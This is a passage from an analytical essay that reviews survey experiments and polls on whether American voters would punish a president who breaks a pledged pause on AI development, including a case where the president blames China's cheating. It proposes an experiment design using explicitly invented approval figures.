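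These results show the most that an excuse could do for a president who resumed AI development. They suggest that a good enough reason could remove the political penalty entirely, but respondents did not have to decide whether to believe the reason, because the story stated as fact that the president had received the information and that military experts agreed. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty, intelligence slightly more. A president who resumed AI development could probably find experts to support the decision, but other experts would immediately oppose it in public. Whether voters would believe a president who accused China of cheating is a separate question.

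Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller penalty for backing in. One is that people assume the president had a good reason. Among respondents whose story mentioned no new information, those who read about a president backing in were 8 points more likely to assume the president had received some. People can easily believe that a president who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it must have learned something alarming. If a leader resumed AI development, some voters would probably assume that the intelligence agencies had seen something in China. Others would notice how much money American companies stood to make and assume a worse motive.

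The other explanation is that the threat was worded more clearly than the promise. The threat named the action that would trigger it, so respondents could easily see that the president had not followed through. The promise had no stated conditions, and Levy and colleagues suspect that many people read it as a promise to stay out "at this time". On that reading, the president who later sent troops had not clearly broken it. If they are right, voters should punish a leader more for breaking a pledge with a measurable cap and an end date than for breaking a vague promise to "pause AI", though they left that test to later studies.

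Levy and colleagues also asked respondents about the president's competence and about America's reputation and credibility. Backing out raised the share who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8 and had little effect on how respondents saw America's reputation. But respondents thought the two reversals damaged American credibility by similar amounts, with each raising by more than 30 points the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises. Even so, the president who backed in lost only about half as much approval as the one who backed out. Levy and colleagues describe these answers as preliminary, partly because people may understand words like "reputation" in different ways.

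This is discouraging for a Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American pause. American voters might agree that breaking the pledge damaged their country's credibility and still mostly forgive the president who broke it.

### How reliable the penalty is

Researchers have found the penalty for backing in less consistently than the one for backing out. Takei (2025) reviews the evidence in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* and calls it mixed. In 2017, Quek used a design similar to that of Levy and colleagues and also found that people punish a leader for violating a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in 2023, they found no penalty for backing in. Takei suggests that the penalty may depend on time and context.

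The sample is one possible source of instability. Of the Mechanical Turk respondents in 2014, 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of American adults, and 47% had a degree, compared with 30%. Levy and colleagues found effects of similar size among men and women, and among more and less educated people, so the make-up of the sample probably does not explain the original result. Public attitudes towards American military action can also change a good deal in nine years.

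Judging from these experiments, breaking a promise of restraint probably lowers a president's approval by somewhere between zero and about 12 points when the story includes no excuse. The evidence that bluffing lowers support is stronger, but a bluff is less like an AI pause.

### How a broken assurance looks from abroad

Takei's own experiment measures whether outsiders still trust a country that has broken a promise of peace, not whether its leader loses support at home. In May 2024 Takei surveyed 1,515 American adults through Prolific, an online research platform, using a sample that matched the US population on gender, race and party. They read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitments, to a peaceful rise in China's case and to military restraint in Japan's. Everyone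 then said how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

Learning about the earlier promise reduced the share who would believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan the drop was 5 percentage points, which could have been chance, although a finer four-point scale did show a small loss (0.16 points, compared with 0.40 for China). Takei had predicted this difference, since people tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances.

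In an AI version of this experiment, Chinese respondents would read that the United States had resumed development after pledging a pause. If they reacted as Americans did to China's build-up, American promises would lose much of their credibility in China, while people in Britain or Japan might largely excuse the resumption. The damage would be limited, since Takei's respondents still wanted to cooperate on matters of mutual concern with a country whose promises they doubted. A president might keep a pause to protect later negotiations with China, but this would not affect an election unless voters shared that concern. Patell and Guest cite Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. But the experiment concerns damage to a country's standing abroad, so it does not resolve their own doubt about whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to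 an adversary.

The experiment also suggests how much it matters to remind people of a promise. Every respondent who read about China saw the same build-up, and only the reference to an earlier promise differed. Takei assumed that few Americans would already know about that promise. Voters may similarly forget the terms of an AI pause a year or two after the announcement, and an opposition party that reminded them might seriously hurt a president who had resumed development. But if Americans judge their own government at least as kindly as they judge an ally, the effect may be closer to the 5 points for Japan than to the 18 for China.

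### Broken promises on trade

Trade agreements are in some ways a better comparison for an AI pause than wars are, because they involve no troops, the gains and losses are largely economic, and voters disagree about the policy itself. In *Promises or Policies?* (2012, final version 2014), Chaudoin asked whether people care more about a leader's consistency or about the policy. Some respondents learned that a trade policy would break an international agreement, and others judged the policy without that information. The first case corresponds to resuming AI development after pledging a pause, and the second to developing AI without ever having pledged one.

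Chaudoin found that the broken agreement mattered mainly to people without strong views on trade. People with firm opinions for or against protecting American industry judged the leader largely by whether they liked the policy, and learning about the agreement changed their answers little. This supports Snyder and Borghard's view that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader is consistent.

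If AI works the same way, voters who are frightened of it will condemn the resumption with or without a pledge, and those who want to stay ahead of China will welcome it. The penalty for inconsistency would come from people in between, including some who want both a slower pace and an American lead. A broken promise might sway them because their views on the policy are mixed, but many may care too little about AI to let it decide their vote. A pause might also shrink this group. After a year of argument about whether to continue, more people would have firm opinions, and the president's original promise would matter less to them.

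Bearce and Cook (2015) described the experimental results to date as "somewhat mixed", and differences among the studies may partly explain why. Tomz and Levy et al. both asked about an invented foreign war, on which few respondents could have had a settled opinion. Chaudoin asked about trade, on which some people did. The penalty for inconsistency was easiest to see where people had no prior view of the policy. It is hard to say whether AI is more like the invented war or trade, since the technology is unfamiliar but a majority of Americans already tell pollsters it is moving too fast.

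### What a short story leaves out

These experiments are a good way to test whether a broken promise shifts opinion in a particular direction, and whether one kind of broken promise shifts it more than another. They are a much weaker guide to how large the effect would be in an election.

Respondents in these experiments all read what the president promised and, a few sentences later, that the president did something else. Many voters would miss one or both. If the 12-point loss that Levy and colleagues found applied to AI, and only half the electorate noticed the broken pledge, the average loss would be about 6 points. That figure covers only approval of how the president handled one situation. Overall approval would probably fall by less, because it also depends on prices, jobs and everything else a president does. Most of the scenarios also leave out the president's party, although supporters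 tend to forgive their own side.

Participants in experiments also usually give their opinion within minutes of learning the news. A president who resumed AI development two years before an election would have that time to justify the decision or change the subject. The penalty could also grow. If an AI system caused a serious accident after the resumption, voters who had barely noticed the broken pledge might remember it, and the president's opponents would remind them. Levy and colleagues deliberately left out the consequences of sending troops so that people would judge the decision alone. Their results therefore cannot show how a good or bad outcome would change the penalty.

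These invented wars also differ from an AI pause because sending soldiers abroad can rally people behind a president and make them fear casualties. Restarting data centres would do neither in the same way, and it is hard to know which effect matters more. If a patriotic rally was helping the president who backed in, a leader who resumed AI development might lose more than 12 points. If fear of casualties was hurting that president, the leader might lose less.

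The invasion scenario covers a single crisis, but a pause could last for years and continue after the president who announced it leaves office. None of these experiments includes a successor who inherits the promise, so they cannot show whether voters would punish a new president for ending a predecessor's pause, or whether it would matter if the two presidents belonged to the same party.

A breach of an AI pause would also be less obvious. In the scenario used by Levy and colleagues, the president either deploys troops or does not, whereas voters could disagree about whether raising a cap or exempting military systems amounts to resuming development. The trade agreements in Chaudoin's experiment are a closer comparison, because governments argue about whether a tariff violates a treaty, but he told his respondents that the agreement had been broken.

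### An experiment on an AI pledge

A better test would use an AI pause and vary what the president said about how long it would last. In every version, the president would stop companies from training AI systems above a stated size. Some respondents would read that the president promised to keep this limit for two years, others that the president promised to keep it for as long as China kept a similar one, and the rest that the president made no promise about its length. After a year, inspectors would report that China had kept its own limit. The president would then either keep the American limit or lift it.

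This gives six groups. Those whose president made no promise and then lifted the limit are the group that the earlier experiments lack, since that president does the same thing as the one who breaks a pledge but has not broken a promise. Suppose approval came out as follows, again with invented figures:

| | Keeps the limit | Lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Promised two years | 55% | 40% |
| Made no promise | 52% | 46% |

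The president who promised two years loses 15 points by lifting the limit. Of these, 3 are lost credit for keeping the promise (55 against 52), 6 are the penalty for the policy itself (52 against 46) and 6 are the penalty for inconsistency (46 against 40). A researcher could not separate these three effects without the bottom row. Comparing this promise with the China-linked one would show whether voters take a conditional pledge as seriously as one with a fixed date when the condition still holds.

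The researchers could then make the breach less clear for some respondents. The president might keep the limit but allow one very large training run and call it safety research. If approval hardly fell, that would suggest leaders could escape a pledge by redefining it, as Snyder and Borghard argue they do with threats. Another variation would not mention the original promise when the president lifts the limit, so respondents would have to recall it from earlier in the survey. Comparing these respondents with others who were reminded would show how much the penalty depends on the opposition or the press to remind voters.

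Respondents should answer questions about AI and about how the United States should treat its rivals before they read the story, because the story might change their answers. If Chaudoin's result holds here, people with weak views on AI will punish a leader more for the inconsistency itself. Kertzer and Brutger's work raises the question of whether hawks, who punish empty threats, would also punish a broken promise of restraint.

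The sample would have to be larger than in most of the earlier studies. Takei calculated that about 390 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 10 percentage points on a question where about half approve. Detecting a 6-point penalty for inconsistency with the same reliability would take nearly 1,100 people per group, or more than 6,500 for all six. Testing whether hawks and doves differ by 6 points in how much they punish inconsistency would take about four times as many. Researchers with less money could drop the China-linked promise and start with the four groups in the table.

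Approval alone would not show whether anyone would change their vote. The researchers could instead ask some respondents to choose between two candidates who differed in party and in their records on the AI pledge, prices and health care. This would show how much the broken pledge mattered relative to other issues. The researchers could also contact the same people a month later, ask what the president had promised, and see whether those who remembered still held it against the president.

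## Experiments on blaming a rival, and on hawks and doves

A president who resumed AI development after a pause would almost certainly give a reason, and the most useful one would be that China had cheated. Researchers do not seem to have tested that excuse on voters in an experiment about AI. They have tested excuses for abandoning military threats, and in separate experiments they have asked whether people still want their own country to hold back after other countries stop doing so. Support for restraint mostly survives on climate change but weakens on autonomous weapons.

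### Excuses for changing course

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz began this line of work with *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). In their experiment, as in Tomz's, a president threatened an invader and then did nothing. Respondents who also read that new information had prompted the change judged the president less harshly. Levy and colleagues later found that this explanation also helped a president who backed out of a threat, but helped less when the president had broken a promise to stay out, which is closer to resuming AI development.

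A leader may be able to excuse a retreat without citing new information. In the experiment in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), the president who backed down from a threat was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or "The President". Respondents punished the retreat largely regardless of party. Trump and Obama could both reduce the damage by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats, who doubted Trump's credibility, accepted this justification from him.

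A president who restarted AI development could also say that the decision served the national interest, without accusing China of anything. But backing down from a threat usually keeps the country out of a war, so many people are ready to believe that it serves the national interest. With AI, voters would be arguing about whether resuming does.

The rival can also change how much voters punish a reversal. *Untying Hands* (2021) found that when a leader publicly threatens another state, that state can make the leader's public less inclined to punish a retreat by making a counterthreat, offering reassurance or appealing to shared norms. The threatened state wants the leader to retreat, whereas during a pause Beijing would want to make resumption harder. It might do so by letting inspectors in, and it might accidentally make resumption easier by threatening Taiwan, though nobody has tested either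 idea.

In all of these studies, the president's excuse is about the president's own reasons. A president who blamed China would instead be asking voters to agree that American restraint no longer makes sense once China has abandoned its own.

### When other countries fail to cut emissions

Climate change looks like a good test of that claim. Cutting emissions is costly, every country benefits from everyone else's cuts, and each government is tempted to leave the work to others. Theorists of cooperation have long argued that countries can resist this temptation by matching one another, so that if one pollutes, the rest do too. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked whether ordinary people want their governments to behave that way.

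In two surveys on climate change, most people wanted their country to act even if others did not. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% wanted to do as much as possible even if other countries did less, while 21% wanted to do no more than others did. A World Bank survey in 16 countries asked what people's own government should do if the other countries at the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to reach an agreement, and 86% still favoured action. Americans were less willing than average to act regardless of other countries, but about three-quarters of them supported doing so in each survey.

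Tingley and Tomz checked whether people supported acting alone because they thought cutting emissions was free. They compared World Bank respondents who expected higher energy prices with those who did not. In every country, those who expected higher prices were at least as willing to act alone.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries increased their use of fossil fuels, kept it steady or reduced it. They scored answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large cut. When other countries kept their use steady, the average was 53. It rose to 64 when others made small cuts and to more than 70 when they made large ones, but it did not fall when others burned more. Over half of the respondents gave the same answer in every scenario. About 23% wanted the United States to follow other countries in both directions, while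 5% wanted it to do the opposite, either to make up for foreign pollution or because foreign cuts let Americans relax their own efforts.

If public opinion on AI showed a similar asymmetry, evidence that China was complying would increase American support for a pause, and evidence that it was not would reduce support only slightly. That would help a president who wanted to keep the pause. However, Tingley and Tomz suggest that Americans may have refused to match foreign pollution because they did not want smog at home, or because they were making no sacrifice that they could withdraw. Neither reason clearly applies to a pause on AI development, which has no obvious equivalent of smog and is a sacrifice that a government can withdraw quickly.

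One of their scenarios comes closer to a broken pledge. A country had said five years earlier that it would use less fossil fuel and had since used much more. Half the respondents read that it had made this promise in a treaty. Respondents could choose as many responses as they liked.

| What the United States should do | Country had only said it would cut | Country had signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
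| Increase its own use of fossil fuels | 3% | 2% |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with the country | 37% | 51% |
| Take no action | 19% | 11% |

People were angry when another country broke its promise, and angrier if the promise was a treaty, but almost nobody wanted the United States to break its own promise in response. They wanted to punish the country in some other way. The obvious equivalent for AI would be to stop selling China advanced chips, which an American president could do without restarting development. Voters might therefore ask a president who resumed development after China cheated why sanctions would not have been enough. That objection would be weaker if the United States had already cut off most of the chips.

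The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, and 53% were Democrats. Each person answered all five questions about other countries' emissions, which may have encouraged some to give the same answer throughout to look principled. The general pattern does not depend on this sample, because surveys by Anthony Leiserowitz and his colleagues between 2002 and 2013 repeatedly found that about 80% of Americans with an opinion wanted to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did.

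### What happened to support for the Paris agreement

Under the 2015 Paris agreement each government sets its own target, so a country has little formal protection against others that fall short. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) tested whether such failures would weaken public support by surveying about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that another country had increased its coal use, told a second that other countries had reduced theirs, and gave a third no information. Respondents then chose five times between two possible climate agreements that differed in features such as household cost, legal force and which large emitters took part.

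Information about other countries had almost no effect on the Chinese respondents. It had some effect on the Americans, though often in an unexpected direction. Americans told that other countries were burning more coal cared less about the cost of an agreement. Those told that China was burning more were more eager to include China and to make the agreement legally binding. The largest drop that Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer highlight came from news that Britain was using more coal. This news reduced the probability of choosing the most popular agreement by 12 points, but that probability stayed above 75%.

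Respondents always had to choose one of two agreements, so the experiment shows which terms they preferred but not whether they would rather have given up on Paris altogether. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer also acknowledge that they did not ask whether people would support a government that weakened its own pledge because others had weakened theirs. A president who blamed China for the end of an AI pause would be asking voters for that kind of support.

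*Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) reports a later pair of experiments with less uniform results. News that other countries were cutting emissions again increased support for cuts at home. When emissions abroad rose, whether people wanted their own country to respond in kind depended on which country was responsible and on their own country's record. This matters for AI because the other country would be China, whose failures Americans may judge more harshly than Britain's.

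Two other climate studies are relevant to how a leader should word a pledge. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports that Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris agreement, even though its targets are voluntary. If a pause pledge had the same effect, promising a pause would make it more popular, and the president would later lose more support by ending it. In the earlier worked example, the pledge would both create an inconsistency cost and increase the policy cost of resuming.

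*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* examines how one country's pledge affects public opinion in another, across ten large emitters. Only unconditional pledges made foreign publics more supportive of ambitious policies. On this evidence, a conditional pledge by an American president might do little to win over people in Britain or France. That would probably matter less in Beijing, where the government does not depend on public support in the same way. Climate restraint does not seem unpopular in China anyway. In *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, Bernauer, Dong and colleagues (2016) found strong support among Chinese respondents for cutting emissions without waiting for others.

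### When other countries build the weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans opposed them. Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2012 study of excuses, repeated a version of her question and added conditions. Some respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, and others read that they were more effective than the alternatives. Without any such information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In his 2016 article, Horowitz also reported that fear of other countries developing the weapons made people more willing to have their own country develop them.

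In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given his respondents arguments for the weapons and none against. Horowitz had not, for example, asked anyone to imagine the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians. He replied that he had left out unfavourable conditions because opposition was the starting point, and he wanted to see whether it would survive good arguments for the weapons. He also argued that most people know little about the subject, so their opinions will depend on how politicians present it.

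If a president accused China of cheating, Horowitz is probably right that voters would hear the accusation in the president's words and adjust their views. But Carpenter's objection means that Horowitz's experiment measures what happens when only one side speaks. After a real resumption, opponents would be talking about accidents and lost jobs, so the shift towards the president would probably be smaller.

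Researchers have since repeated the main result with newer data. *AI on the Battlefield?* used a survey of 2,500 Americans, some of whom read that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This made them more supportive of the United States doing so. The effect appeared whether the other countries were rivals or allies, so fear may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps some people take development elsewhere as a sign that the weapons are normal, or do not want their country to be behind anyone.

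People who heard that other countries were building AI weapons wanted the United States to build them too, but their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield did not change. A president could appeal to both preferences by resuming AI development while proposing a new, better-monitored pause.

A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found the same shift outside academic experiments. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, but opinion changed when they believed another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Horowitz made a stronger claim in a lecture, saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.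 *AI on the Battlefield?* supports the weaker claim that security concerns can override opposition.

Voters may care less about who the enemy is than about whether there is one. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the opponent and the risk of the weapon hitting the wrong target. Support changed with the risk in much the same way in all four countries, but there was no significant difference between facing a terrorist group and facing an aggressive state. Information about danger can therefore change opinion too, which gives a president who wants to keep a pause an argument to make.

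### Why people treat the two cases differently

One likely reason is that cutting emissions remains useful when other countries fail to do the same, while giving up a weapon loses most of its purpose. A tonne of carbon that Americans do not burn reduces warming by the same amount whether or not China burns one. If the United States gives up a weapon, the main benefit is that its rivals may give it up as well. Once they have the weapon, going without it is simply a disadvantage.

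An AI pause has something of both. As an invented example, suppose a voter thinks that any country developing advanced AI without limits has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and that the two countries' risks are independent. American resumption would raise the total risk from zero to 10% if China is complying, and from 10% to 19% if China is cheating. A voter who cares only about accidents therefore has almost as much reason to keep the pause if China cheats as if it complies.

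Another voter might care mainly about which country is ahead. That voter would accept the pause while both countries observe it, but consider it dangerous as soon as one country stops. People seem to think about weapons in the same way.

Another argument for resuming appeals to people who are frightened of AI. Suppose that only the first country to build a very powerful system creates the risk, and that a voter puts the chance of disaster at 20% if China is first and 10% if the United States is. Resuming so that the United States finishes first instead of China would then halve the danger. Climate policy has no close equivalent, since carbon emissions do the same harm whichever country they come from. The argument depends on American companies being more careful than Chinese ones, and on a race leaving them time to be careful.

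I think most American voters would see an AI pause as more like a weapons issue than a climate issue, at least in a dispute with China. American politicians already talk about AI as a race. A president who resumed development would use that language, and the weapons experiments show that it can work. The climate experiments are a better guide to voters who mainly worry about losing control of the technology. If there are many of them, a president could prove that China cheated and still lose votes by resuming.

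The climate and weapons studies are limited because they measure support for a policy, not whether people would punish a leader who promised restraint and then abandoned it. Someone can want the United States to build a weapon and still think less of a president who builds it after promising not to.

### Who supports military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) casts some doubt on whether fear of AI reliably makes people favour restraint. If it does, frightened voters should be the most likely to resist an appeal to Chinese cheating. The paper reports a January 2026 survey on military AI of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated how appropriate it would be to use AI for six purposes, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.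 Support was lower for lethal uses and for more automated ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular in every country.

The belief that AI would benefit society was the survey's strongest predictor of support for military AI, followed by hawkishness. Jungherr and colleagues measured hawkishness by asking, for instance, whether war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests and whether a country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system.

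Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The risks they asked about included mass unemployment, losing control over people's lives and threats to the existence of humanity, which are much the same fears that lead people to want a pause. They suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. Such people would want their own side to have the technology because it is dangerous. It is also possible that people who expect AI to be powerful simply agree with more statements about it, good or bad.

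Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as were people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world. The argument for developing AI before rivals do depends on that kind of trust.

The survey was conducted at one point in time and shows only which attitudes go together. It included no questions about a pause, or about what people would think if a rival broke one. Still, the results give reason to doubt that everyone who calls AI dangerous would oppose resumption. They also suggest that enthusiasm for AI might predict approval of resumption better than hawkishness does.

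### Why people might believe the accusation too easily

Voters may be quick to believe that China has cheated even when it has not. In the article *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that ordinary mistakes in judgment tend to make people more hawkish than the facts justify. They listed biases that psychologists had found over forty years and concluded that all of them favoured hawks.

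One of these biases is the tendency to blame a rival's behaviour on its character and overlook its circumstances, which underlies Takei's prediction about China and Japan. If a Chinese laboratory released a better model during an AI pause, Americans who already distrusted China would be inclined to see the release as proof of cheating.

People also discount a proposal because of who made it. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon discuss, Israeli Jews thought less of a peace plan drafted by their own government when they believed that Palestinians had written it. If Beijing offered to open its data centres to inspectors, some Americans would probably suspect a trick just because the offer came from Beijing. However, *Untying Hands* found that reassurance from a rival can affect the public, though in a crisis where the public's own leader was making threats.

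A third bias is the tendency to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Kahneman and Renshon ask readers to choose between losing $890 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Most people take the gamble, even though its average loss is $900. Leaders who are losing a war may fight on for the same reason. A public that saw the American lead in AI shrinking might prefer a risky resumption to a small but certain reduction in that lead.

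How far this carries over to a pause is uncertain. Loss aversion could also favour the pause, because voters who feared losing their jobs to AI would see resumption as the source of the loss. Hawks are also sometimes right. Kahneman and Renshon themselves noted that British hawks in the 1930s judged Hitler better than the doves did. Their argument implies that true and false accusations may be about equally persuasive, in which case the pledge would do little to restrain a president willing to make a false one.

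### How voters judge hawks and doves who make peace

The saying that only Nixon could go to China refers to Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Beijing, when few Americans could accuse him of being soft because he had built his career on opposing communism. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), with survey experiments that varied whether the leader seeking better relations with an enemy was a hawk or a dove. Respondents had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to regard a hawk who did so as a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

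In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that dovish presidents have to concede more to get an arms control treaty approved, because they must convince people who suspect that doves will sign anything. Hawks in Congress can demand more military spending in return for their support. For example, while seeking the Senate's approval for the 2010 New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on modernising the American nuclear weapons complex.

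A dove seeking an AI pause might have to strike a similar bargain, offering hawks more chips for the military or agreeing that companies could keep building data centres while they stopped training larger models. Each concession would make the pause easier to pass and quicker to reverse, since the computing power needed to resume would already be in place. Chinese officials would also notice that the pause could be reversed quickly.

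### What a hawk and a dove would risk by resuming

Mattes and Weeks studied leaders who make peace, but nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on leaders who make peace and then abandon it. The conclusions below are inferences from their results and from the experiments on broken promises.

If a hawk resumed development while China was complying, the hawk's most loyal supporters, who probably never liked the pause, would be glad to see it end. The hawk would lose voters in the middle, some of whom had approved of the pledge because it made the hawk look moderate and would now have reason to doubt that. A dove who did the same would lose supporters who had wanted the pause, gain few hawks, and look incompetent for breaking a promise for no good reason. I expect the dove would lose more support overall, mainly because so many of the dove's own voters would object. Many of them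 might still prefer the dove to a hawkish opponent in a general election, so the damage could show up as low turnout or a challenge from within the party.

If China had clearly cheated, a hawk would be in a strong position. Mattes and Weeks found that hawks keep their advantage even after failure, so voters would probably forgive a hawk for having tried a pause. A dove would have to answer the charge of having trusted Beijing. Resuming quickly might limit that damage, while a dove who kept the pause going would be open to accusations of weakness that usually do little harm to a hawk.

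When it is disputed whether China cheated, voters may be more likely to believe a dove than a hawk. Voters trust a hawk who makes peace partly because the hawk is acting against type, and a dove who accuses China of cheating is also acting against type. Voters might reason that someone who wanted the pause so much would not invent a breach. On the invented figures used earlier, a president who resumes loses 15 − 22*p* points of approval, where *p* is the share of voters who believe the accusation. If 60% believed the dove and 45% believed the hawk, the dove would lose about 2 points and the hawk about 5. But voters might also penalize the dove for having been naive, which could easily cancel this advantage.

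Neither a hawkish nor a dovish president would look entirely safe to Beijing. A dove would have more to lose by resuming without cause, which makes a dove's promise more credible while that president is in office. But hawks would attack the pledge throughout, and one of them might win the next election and end it. A hawk's pledge would meet less opposition at home, but the hawk's supporters would do little to hold the president to it.

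These findings are harder to apply to AI because a leader can act against type on either China or the technology. Trump has been reluctant to slow AI development, so a pause from him would surprise people whatever they thought of his China policy, and some might trust it more for that reason. Few people would be surprised if he then resumed development, and voters who had always expected it might hold it against him less than they would against a president who had campaigned on stopping.

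## What polls say about slowing AI, and what changes when China is mentioned

How much support a president would lose by resuming AI development depends partly on how many voters wanted the pause. Polls cannot measure how many voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to pause, because no president has yet made one, but they suggest how many would dislike resuming development. Most Americans want AI to slow down, but far fewer would choose a pause if they could have strict safety rules instead. Support for limits also falls when a poll mentions China, though people who want limits still outnumber those who want speed.

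### Views on the pace of AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September, in which 64% said AI is developing too quickly. About a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% called it too slow. Majorities of both parties said too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans giving that answer.

Other pollsters get similar figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 17 to 23 February in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% were happy with the pace, 2% wanted more speed and 16% were unsure. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Demand for regulation may also be growing.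 Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share saying the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

People who think AI is moving too fast may want a pause, but they may just as easily want safety tests, fewer data centres or protection for their jobs. In the September survey by CBS News and YouGov, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. "Stopping AI" could sound like giving up the chatbots people already use, but a pause on training more powerful systems would leave those running. A president announcing a pause would have to explain that difference, and opponents would probably try to obscure it.

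### Support for a pause

About two-thirds of Americans support a pause when a pollster offers no other policy to compare it with. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a survey of 1,509 adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Verasight told them that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on building systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Of the respondents, 67% supported the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure.

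The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, has published similar results. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October and found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers had proven the technology safe. In the institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed that the government should prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute has an interest in these results, but they are close to Verasight's figure, so its sponsorship probably did not inflate them by much.

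Support for a ban is less firm than that 69% suggests. In the February survey, 45% agreed strongly with prohibiting superintelligence and 24% were not sure. In the same survey, 69% agreed strongly that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and 14% were not sure. Bryson Gillette let people support several approaches at once, and nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, the most popular option. Among the people who knew least about what AI can do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development. Some of them probably backed both, which suggests that they were agreeing with whatever the pollster proposed.

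All three questions described a pause that would end once it had achieved something, such as better regulation or proof of safety. A president who resumed development because the safety work had succeeded would be doing roughly what these respondents agreed to, but one who resumed because of China would be ending the pause before it had met its goal, and would need voters to care more about competing with China than about that goal.

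### A pause against other policies

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours a cautious approach to AI, tested a pause against specific alternatives. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording. Respondents chose between two of three policies at a time:

- *No regulation*, under which only the users of an AI model would be responsible for illegal activity.
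- *A ban*, under which building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proven that they would be safe.
- *Regulatory guardrails*, under which companies would have to meet safety and security standards that prevented extreme risks, including AI evading human control.

The ban is a pause in everything but name. The table gives the percentage choosing each option, and the remainder were not sure.

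| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78 to 8 | 82 to 7 | 77 to 9 | 74 to 8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63 to 17 | 73 to 11 | 56 to 24 | 60 to 17 |
| Ban or guardrails | 21 to 66 | 26 to 64 | 18 to 69 | 19 to 66 |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. At least 42% of these voters therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute reads support for the ban mainly as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The pattern was the same for data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, 57% wanted to keep new data centres out of their community, compared with 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

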